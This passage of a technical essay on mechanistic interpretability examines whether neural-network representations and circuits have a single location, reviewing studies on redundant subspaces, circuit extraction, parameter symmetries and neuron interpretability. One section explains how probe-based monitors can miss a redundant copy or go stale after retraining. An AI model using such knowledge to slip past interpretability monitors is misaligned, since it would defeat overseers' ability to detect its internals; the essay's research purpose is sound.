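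Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the right answer and the intermediate one. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the cutoff after looking at the Qwen results. The 28 cases also aren't independent, because many questions appear for more than one model.

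There should be more disjoint sufficient subsets when the model starts closer to the other answer. Suppose that three neurons each lower the margin between the two answers by 2. If the margin is 1, any one of them changes the answer, so there are three disjoint sufficient subsets. If the margin is 3, it takes two neurons to change the answer, and any two pairs chosen from three neurons share one, so no two sufficient subsets are disjoint. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

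The margin can't explain everything, though. If the neurons' effects simply added up and none opposed the others, two disjoint subsets could both succeed only when the full group's effect was more than twice the margin. Of the seven questions common to all three models, five had disjoint subsets in Gemma and four in Llama. These are majorities, so the median effect of the full group should have been more than twice the margin in both models. The reported medians are 1.80 and 1.83 times the margin. For some questions, therefore, either two subsets have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, or other neurons in the group oppose them.

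It is less clear that the disjoint subsets do the same job. In the typical case, patching the full group raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7, so one subset could work mainly by promoting "Simba" and another by suppressing "Scar", and both would pass. Yavuz didn't check the disjoint subsets by having the model generate text. Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons this way, for *The Lion King* in Qwen, but they all shared the same two neurons. Part of the effect is just disruption, since patching the group with values from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85–92% of the margin.

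### Alternatives that carry no content

Neurons can have interchangeable effects without representing anything about the question. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons based on how much harm setting them to zero caused.

These neurons passed the usual checks. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly. Zeroing the group chosen on the first ten questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. For eight of the first ten questions, there were disjoint subsets that each produced half of the full effect.

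When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average with a magnitude of about 2.5. The answer depends on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about which city is right, so the results don't show that the model stores the city in several places.

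The extreme case of this is the component Geiger and colleagues imagined, described earlier, which has the same value on every input. Ablation to zero can reveal any number of disjoint groups that supply a constant, and none of them would be where the variable is located. A count of alternatives should therefore use interchange, or at least ablation to the average, which also had almost no effect here.

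### Extracting the same circuit many times

Researchers can't test every circuit in larger networks. Instead, they use an extraction algorithm that removes connections, or edges, that seem unimportant until a small circuit remains. Each run produces one circuit, so they look for alternatives by running the algorithm repeatedly.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". For each model, they ran three extractions on each of five token sets, using fresh samples each time. Four of the sets differed in how common their tokens were, and the fifth was mixed.

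The circuits varied a lot, especially in the largest model, where only 21–27% of the edges from three extractions with the same token set appeared in all three. Even so, a circuit was almost exactly as accurate on the data from another extraction as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm may be sampling from a class of equally valid circuits.

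The circuits differed mostly in edges that weren't needed. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five token sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared for only one token set had 0% accuracy by themselves, and about nine in ten of them showed up in only one of three extractions. Adding these edges to the ones common to all five sets improved accuracy, but almost as much on other tokens as on the tokens the edges came from. This looks more like one mechanism with interchangeable parts than many mechanisms.

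Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variation: the algorithm may be unstable, several minimal circuits may work equally well, or the model may have independent pathways. They consider the first two established and the third undecided. One of their results counts against fully independent pathways. When they removed a circuit from the model, accuracy was 0% in 69 of 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the others. A second complete pathway outside the circuit should have let the model still do the task.

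They also swapped residual-stream activations between inputs with rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time, as often as for swaps between inputs of the same kind. The swaps replaced the whole stream at the last token and worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream probably already contains the answer. A swap would then succeed whichever circuit had produced the answer, so this result doesn't show that the different circuits use the same representation.

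The count also depends on whether a study works with individual edges or whole components. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not just the edges the algorithm chose. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five token sets, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. In the largest model, this made a set of edges that fell far short of the full circuit look almost complete.

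### Circuits that avoid each other

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternatives more aggressively by penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones, much as the search for orthogonal subspaces excludes earlier directions. In GPT-2, on the name-completion task, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit gave the right name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits.

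This overlap is about twice what would be expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in their scheme, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9% of the combined total.

Over 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different edges and had only 11 in common. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the runs don't converge on a common core. But each run adds edges to the total, so the shared fraction would shrink even if every circuit contained the same essential edges plus several hundred dispensable ones. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. When the researchers reduced the circuit to an intersection of 11 edges, it still gave the right name over 90% of the time, which suggests that the runs do share a core.

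The removal test also suggests that the two original circuits aren't independent. Removing the first leaves 93% of the second's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. If the circuits were independent, the second would still work without the first. The method may even be biased against finding independent circuits, because it favors circuits whose removal ruins performance, and removing a circuit with a complete, separate substitute wouldn't do that.

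From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the values of one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. This circuit alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It has no edges into the head's queries or keys, which decide where a head attends, so the head can only average over the prompt. The full model therefore can't be using the same procedure. The head could still favour the right name by lowering the logit of every name it reads, which would lower the wrong name's logit more because that name appears twice.

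They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that no single edge is indispensable, but the model clearly needs at least two of the three. This is strange because the edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them should break it. The edges must have other effects in the full model.

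### Stricter tests leave fewer alternatives

When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole name-completion task. It did find accurate circuits without those edges when they split the task by the order of the two names and searched for each order separately. An alternative that works on narrow inputs may therefore fail on more varied ones.

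How much circuits overlap also depends on the output they must produce. With another extraction method, circuits from different random starts overlapped by as little as 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap was 34%. The second set of circuits was larger, and larger circuits overlap more by chance, but the size difference was far too small to explain the increase.

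Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a small amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of those amounts. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, so many different sets of edges must have nearly the same sum. The small differences between them don't change the answer as long as the right answer leads by a clear margin. Assuming that the effects of edges approximately add up, Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that accurate circuits with little overlap exist. The argument doesn't show whether the network uses any of these circuits as a unit. It does explain why a stricter test would leave fewer of them, since most sums that match on one number would not match on thousands.

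### Spare capacity

Larger networks tend to have more alternatives. Méloux and colleagues saw this among their small networks. Makou and colleagues' repeated extractions agreed on 68–73% of edges in the smallest Pythia model and 21–27% in the largest.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, followed up on Méloux and colleagues' result by varying the design and training of small networks on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, had only a weak link with uniqueness, as did making the network's features more orthogonal. Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more and more redundant circuits.

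In that last result, the number of alternatives again depends on the unit of counting. A researcher would find more alternatives for simple tasks by counting circuits, but only one by counting pathways.

### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Spare capacity makes room for alternatives, but we can't tell from it alone what form they take. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study this question for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. They prove that a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing one of these changes.

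The simplest symmetry is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The network's behaviour doesn't change, but it now has two copies of the variable that the neuron carried, and the next layer adds them up. Another symmetry adds neurons with no outgoing weights, which carry information that the network never reads. A third adds neurons whose contributions cancel. These three cases are much the same as the adding reader, the single-copy reader and the balanced subspaces from earlier sections, respectively.

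Training on behaviour alone doesn't favour any of these versions.

### Pressures that remove the freedom

Something other than the task can still favour particular versions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer,

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden activation and ŷ is the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

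Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't reduce this freedom, because the expected error from that noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every choice of Q. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't reduce it either, for the same reason.

Robustness to noise in the weights does. The hidden activation multiplies noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage therefore depends on the squared size of the hidden activations plus the squared size of the outgoing weights. The table gives this sum for four networks that all output 2y, where y is +1 or −1.

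| Arrangement | Hidden activation | Outgoing weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | √2y | √2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Two copies, both read | (y, y) | (1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Two copies, one read | (y, y) | (2, 0) | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| One neuron and a cancelling pair | (√2y, y, y) | (√2, 1, −1) | 4 + 4 = 8 |

A network under pressure to resist weight noise would lose the unread copy and the cancelling pair. But the penalty is the same for one neuron as for two copies that are both in use, so this pressure wouldn't push the network towards either.

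Braun and colleagues' general result has the same limitation. The networks that best resist weight noise all have the same pairwise similarities between the activations for different inputs, but one network's activations may be a rotation of another's. For example, rotating (√2y, 0) by 45 degrees gives (y, y). The activity lies along a single direction in both networks, but the second network is the adding reader, which is causally degenerate if the test is keeping only one copy.

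Braun and colleagues also tested a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations to form a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. They then made expanded versions that computed the same function as the original. When they added noise to the weights, the versions with duplicated, unread or rescaled neurons got worse faster than the original. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

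The cost formula gives a similar result. Duplicating the single neuron in the table and halving its outgoing weights gives activations of (√2y, √2y) and weights of (0.71, 0.71), for a cost of 4 + 1 = 5. Rescaling the two copies to (y, y) and (1, 1) brings the cost back to 4. The added fragility therefore comes from the imbalance that plain duplication leaves between activations and weights, not from the second copy itself.

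### Network size and harder tasks

Theiss and colleagues reach similar conclusions for non-linear networks. Among networks that compute the same function, the range of possible similarities between a network's activations and any chosen reference grows with the width of the hidden layer, up to a limit. For ReLU and related activation functions, this limit doesn't depend on what the network computes. With few enough test inputs, the pattern of similarities can match almost any reference nearly perfectly, or be nearly its opposite.

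Choosing the smallest weights removes most of this freedom. Features that contribute nothing to the function disappear, and each remaining feature gets a weight that reflects its contribution. Under some further conditions, only one pattern of similarities remains, and it doesn't depend on the network's width.

Both theories compare networks with different weights. Two networks can compute the same function with different representations even if neither has two locations for anything. A theory can also single out one pattern of similarities and still allow a network with two copies, as the table shows. Neither theory covers backups like those behind self-repair, which need at least one more non-linear step after the hidden layer.

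Theiss and colleagues point out that harder tasks don't necessarily leave networks less room to differ if the networks get bigger too, as they usually do in practice, because each extra neuron can restore some of the freedom that the harder task took away. The theory therefore complicates the popular idea that different networks often end up with similar representations because harder problems have fewer solutions.

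## What may be claimed about where a representation is

What researchers may say about a subspace depends on which of the tests described so far it passed.

### Five claims and their evidence

| Claim about a subspace S | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S can control the behaviour | Steering or interchange works on new inputs, and random subspaces do much worse | Whether ordinary inputs ever act through S |
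| The network normally uses S | The coordinates in S follow the variable on ordinary inputs, swapping them changes the output, and checks for a dormant pathway find none | Whether the behaviour would survive without S |
| The behaviour needs S | Ablating S destroys the behaviour and spares unrelated ones, and ablating random subspaces doesn't | Whether S itself contains several alternatives |
| Nothing else would do | Searches through a stated class of subspaces fail, although they can find a planted copy | Subspaces outside that class |
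| S is the natural unit | Methods that ignore the behaviour also pick out S, and S keeps working on new inputs and tasks | Other units that do equally well |

The order isn't strict. A network can need a component that has the same value on every input and so carries no variable. A needed subspace can also contain more than one location. The fallback reader outputs a, or b if a is 0. Ablating the whole plane of a and b destroys its answer, but either copy is enough by itself.

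A failed search for a second copy of a representation is evidence that none exists only if the search could have found one. An experimenter can test this by duplicating a neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and checking whether the search finds the duplicate.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the limits of patching using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which observations show what goes together, interventions show what a change does, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Activation patching is an intervention, so it shows that changing S shifts the output on average over a set of prompts, but not that S is necessary or that nothing else would work equally well.

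An experimenter can test whether a network needs a subspace S by running it on the same prompt with and without S ablated. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Removing GPT-2's three main copying heads did about three times as much damage when the experimenters froze the backup heads as when those heads could respond. Both results measure how much the model needs the copying heads, so researchers have to state which one they report. Even if the behaviour normally depends on S, another subspace may also be able to control the output, so ablating S doesn't show that S is the only one that can.

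Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the method allowed, often because of verbs like "encodes" or phrases like "the circuit". This count depends on how readers interpret such words, and it does not measure how often the findings were wrong.

### Two typical claims, rewritten

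The claim that concept X is stored in direction v usually rests on a probe together with steering or patching. This evidence shows at most that, at the layer and in the model tested, changing the activation along v changes the output as a change in X would, for a measured share of the test inputs. For the sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, that share was 100% for template prompts but only about half for sentences from real reviews. If the patching result also passes the checks for dormant pathways, the researcher can add that the model uses v to carry X on such inputs.

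Even then, "a direction" is safer than "the direction". Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe returns only the single most predictive direction, even when the concept occupies several dimensions. Probes fitted on different datasets can then return different directions within the same subspace, so finding two directions for one concept does not establish that it is represented in two places.

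The claim that erasing v removes X is often weaker than it looks. If v is the probe's own direction, deleting it necessarily makes the probe's reading constant on every input. A newly fitted probe usually recovers X, as Jiang found. If new probes fail too, the researcher can claim that, after this deletion, linear probes trained on this much data can't read X from this layer at these positions. If the model's performance also drops more than it does after a comparable random deletion, the task depends on something in the deleted subspace. Neither result shows that X is gone from the network, since non-linear traces may remain and later layers may rebuild it.

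### What a wrong claim costs

An unjustified claim that a subspace is unique is fairly harmless for steering, which needs only one subspace that works. The same claim can be serious for monitoring, editing and removal, because detecting or removing a concept requires finding every such subspace.

Suppose a probe monitors the fallback reader by reading a. On ordinary inputs a and b are equal, so the monitor is perfectly accurate. If an unusual input sets a to 0 and b to 1, the network outputs +1 but the monitor reads 0. More ordinary test data would never reveal this problem. A monitor at a layer after the two routes merge would catch this case.

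Further training can also make a monitor obsolete. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a combination of a few of them. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In one Pythia-70m model, a dictionary scored 0.907 on the checkpoint it was fitted to, but −0.86 when transferred between training steps 3,000 and 143,000. This is an extreme case, because step 3,000 is 2% of the way through training. In a much smaller network, a transfer between steps 30,000 and 58,000 still scored 0.90–0.95. A developer who continues training a monitored model should at least test the monitor again.

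An edited model may return to its old answer. If an edit changes a from +1 to −1 and leaves b alone, the fallback reader gives the new answer except when an input leaves a at 0. It then reads b and gives the old answer. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to language models revert when someone paraphrases the question. A second route that is active only for some phrasings could cause this, but so could an edit fitted too closely to one wording.

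They also argue that how precisely a representation must be identified depends on its use. A binary classifier still works if the representation is known only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering requires the right subspace, but not the right axes within it. Editing one fact requires separating its representation from those of other facts, because changing a mixture of two facts changes both.

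Concept removal can delete too little or too much. Deleting *a* from the fallback reader leaves its answers intact, so a developer who had checked only *a* would wrongly report that the concept was gone. Deleting every direction from which a probe can read the concept is safer but also removes other content.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) argue that people expect a single explanation partly because they prefer accounts that tie their observations together and find incompatible accounts unsatisfying. Philosophers who accept several explanations of the same thing often have in mind explanations that differ in purpose or level of detail. Méloux and colleagues held both fixed and still found 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms in a network with six hidden neurons.

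Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who insist on a unique explanation. Researchers could require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network, include a causal reason for anything it leaves out, and pass several different kinds of test. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

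Requiring a complete account is reasonable, but it wouldn't give every variable a single location. The complete account of the adding reader is that y is in both a and b and that the reader adds them. A network can have one correct explanation that includes two locations for the same variable.

The pragmatic alternative is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. Méloux and colleagues apply this standard to the dispute over interpretability illusions. A subspace found by DAS can be useful for prediction and control even if it works through a dormant pathway, and they think the two sides no longer disagree once each states its goal. In a related proposal described by Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others recommend choosing measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards the final goal. Joshi and colleagues object that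 success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the goal.

The two-copy toy illustrates this objection, and the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a similar case. Two variables in a causal model are always equal, but only one of them causes the output. The post shows that a formal definition of causal abstraction can still approve a mapping that treats the other as the cause. One commenter suggests adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

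The condition is still worth stating, because users then know when to stop trusting the claim. The pragmatic standard is enough for steering on familiar inputs. A monitor that reads the wrong copy also fails by that standard, but nobody will notice until the copies differ on some input.

### What separately trained networks share

Another response is to explain what all the alternatives have in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for "cores", small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a task and that recur in separately trained networks. The method multiplies a matrix of recorded activations by a matrix of the output's gradients, then keeps the leading components, which are directions that vary across inputs and also affect the output. Schiffman tests each core by keeping only the activations' projection onto it, and by removing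 that projection.

In the simplest experiment, three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional hidden states learned to predict sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each network had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores of different networks were nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of 0.02–0.04, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after the best linear alignment.

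Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or 0.047, so the near-orthogonality isn't evidence of different mechanisms. The high correlations are also nearly guaranteed, because a core only has to distinguish four cases to predict the next symbol, and any two arrangements of four points that each fill three dimensions match after a linear map and a shift. The more informative result is that such a small subspace was both sufficient and necessary in every network.

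Schiffman's results on modular addition are more relevant to degeneracy within one network. Three two-layer transformers learned to add numbers modulo 53, using rotations of different frequencies. As training continued with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance rose sharply. By the end, the networks used nearly all 26 possible frequencies, although one is enough in principle. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had learned to generalise, the cores stayed compact.

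Schiffman attributes this growth to the penalty on large weights. If a task needs a total contribution of 2, one mechanism of strength 2 has a penalty of 2² = 4, while two of strength 1 have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The argument assumes that each contribution is proportional to the size of its weights. In the linear network from the previous section, where a contribution is the product of two weights, the penalty is the same for one neuron as for two copies. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the derivation. They show growing redundancy, but accuracy above chance after some dimensions are removed doesn't mean that the remaining ones could do the whole job.

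In six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, Schiffman found a single direction in late layers for whether a verb should be singular or plural. The score is the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so chance is 0.5. Keeping only this direction gave a score of at least 0.91, reversing it gave at most 0.10, and removing it gave at most 0.25. If nothing else affected the choice, removal should have left the score near 0.5, so some other signal must have been pushing towards the wrong verb, perhaps from a distracting noun such as "cabinets" in "The key next to the cabinets".

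The positions of prompts along this direction correlated at 0.62–0.94 between model families. This supports the claim that the models compute something similar from the prompts, but it is only weak evidence about whether any one model has a second direction for the same purpose.

McCann makes the stronger claim that separately trained networks compute the same function in coordinate systems that differ by a random rotation. The main test used nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random starts. A dictionary fitted to one model scored between −2.11 and 0.75 on another, depending on the layer. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations, and the scores rose to 0.85–0.99.

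High scores after rotation are weaker evidence than they seem. In McCann's smaller network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 0.94–0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activations, so a rotation that only matched the covariances could produce most of the improvement. A better test is whether the same dictionary entries become active on the same inputs. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, so rotation still leaves much of the difference unexplained.

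Another of McCann's results fits poorly with random rotation. Dictionaries fitted separately to different models had closely matching output directions without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9. A random rotation should have turned those directions too, and among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given vector typically has a cosine below 0.2. A shared feature of how the dictionaries were initialised or trained might explain the match.

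A rotation that maps one network's representations perfectly onto another's would not show whether either network is degenerate. The rotation maps every subspace of the first network to a subspace of the second, so two subspaces that hold copies of the same representation would map to two separate subspaces.

### Grounds for preferring one subspace

Sparsity is the most common reason for preferring one description of activations to another. A sparse autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against the number and size of active entries. Joshi and colleagues note that many different dictionaries can meet this standard about equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't single out one explanation by sparsity, even in their tiny networks, and ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation.

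Sparsity can also favour the wrong subspace. In the two-copy toy, each activation is (y, y), so it can be described completely with one entry along the diagonal or with two separate entries for a and b. Sparsity therefore favours the diagonal for all three readers, even the single-copy reader, which ignores b.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* instead looks for subspaces that are independent of each other. Its method starts with many small subspaces and learns a rotation that brings each activation close to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. A subspace holding one variable should contain tight clusters, whereas one that mixes two variables would contain all their combinations. The method merges pairs of subspaces that share too much information and stops when no such pairs remain.

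To evaluate the method, the researchers swapped activity in one subspace at a time in GPT-2 small and measured how concentrated the effect of a known variable, such as the previous token, was across subspaces. Their score is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 if one has the entire effect. The method's subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. This is fairly good evidence that the subspaces are natural units, because the method did not use the evaluated behaviour to find them.

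The three readers in the toy model have identical activations on ordinary inputs, so no method based only on those activations can identify which copy a reader uses. Identifying the copy requires an intervention, or inputs on which the copies differ.

Agreement across varied settings is therefore more useful, as long as the settings separate the candidates. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that varied, up to order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Likewise, a test set can't distinguish two subspaces that always change together across its inputs.

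Ablation can also show which way of dividing the space separates two functions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, the researchers scored how selectively each ablation damaged one task and spared the other. In networks with tanh activation, the score was 0.00 for groups of neurons chosen by their selectivity, 0.08 for the best grouping a search found, 0.37 for orthogonal subspaces and 0.47 for subspaces allowed to be non-orthogonal. In networks with softplus activation, groups of neurons already scored 0.59, and other divisions reached up to 0.73. Whether neurons are good units can therefore depend on the activation function.

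### One job per neuron

Neurons have an advantage over arbitrary directions because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's neurons would generally change what the network computes. But most researchers abandoned neurons as units because so many seemed polysemantic. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives this as a reason to look for other units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also describes neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

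Other work from 2026 is more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one central meaning. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the main estimates, which come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

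Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and acquire related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an early image model, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts turned out to detect V-shapes.

The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project could interpret in 2023, because that project studied GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new audit of GPT-2 XL, in which about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. Since the model hasn't changed, much of the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools or a looser standard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers the standard too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda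 also worries that explaining each neuron could miss what neurons do in combination.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a related finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Together, these results make neurons more plausible as natural units than they seemed a year earlier, at least inside MLP layers.

These results don't show that each job belongs to one neuron. If two neurons both hold y and the next layer adds them, each neuron has exactly one job, which the other also does. Oskin's transformer had many such copies in its first layer. Cammarata also reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, and expects a broad concept like deception to have many smaller parts. So even if a model's neurons were perfectly legible, several groups of them could each produce the same behaviour.

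### A reporting standard for location claims

A report that a representation is in a particular subspace should state:

1. The variable and the output that each of its values should produce.
2. The model and checkpoint, the layer, token position and component, and the number of dimensions. If angles matter, it should also give the units of the coordinates.
3. The intervention, its strength or replacement value, and whether later components could respond.
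4. The inputs, including any variables that always change together in them.
5. The results for control, normal use and necessity separately, on new inputs, with random subspaces and an untrained network for comparison.
6. The search for alternatives: which subspaces it allowed, how many runs it took, and whether it could find a planted copy. If nobody searched, the report should say so.
7. The strongest of the five claims that the results support, in words that don't imply a stronger one.

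In six language models performing the name-completion task, Schiffman found that 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token, 61–88% of the way through the layers, are enough to select the right name. Reversing the activity in these dimensions reverses the choice, but removing them leaves the behaviour largely intact. These results support the claim that the subspace can control the answer but that the models don't need it. The name can also come from the remaining dimensions at that token or from later layers that read from other tokens.
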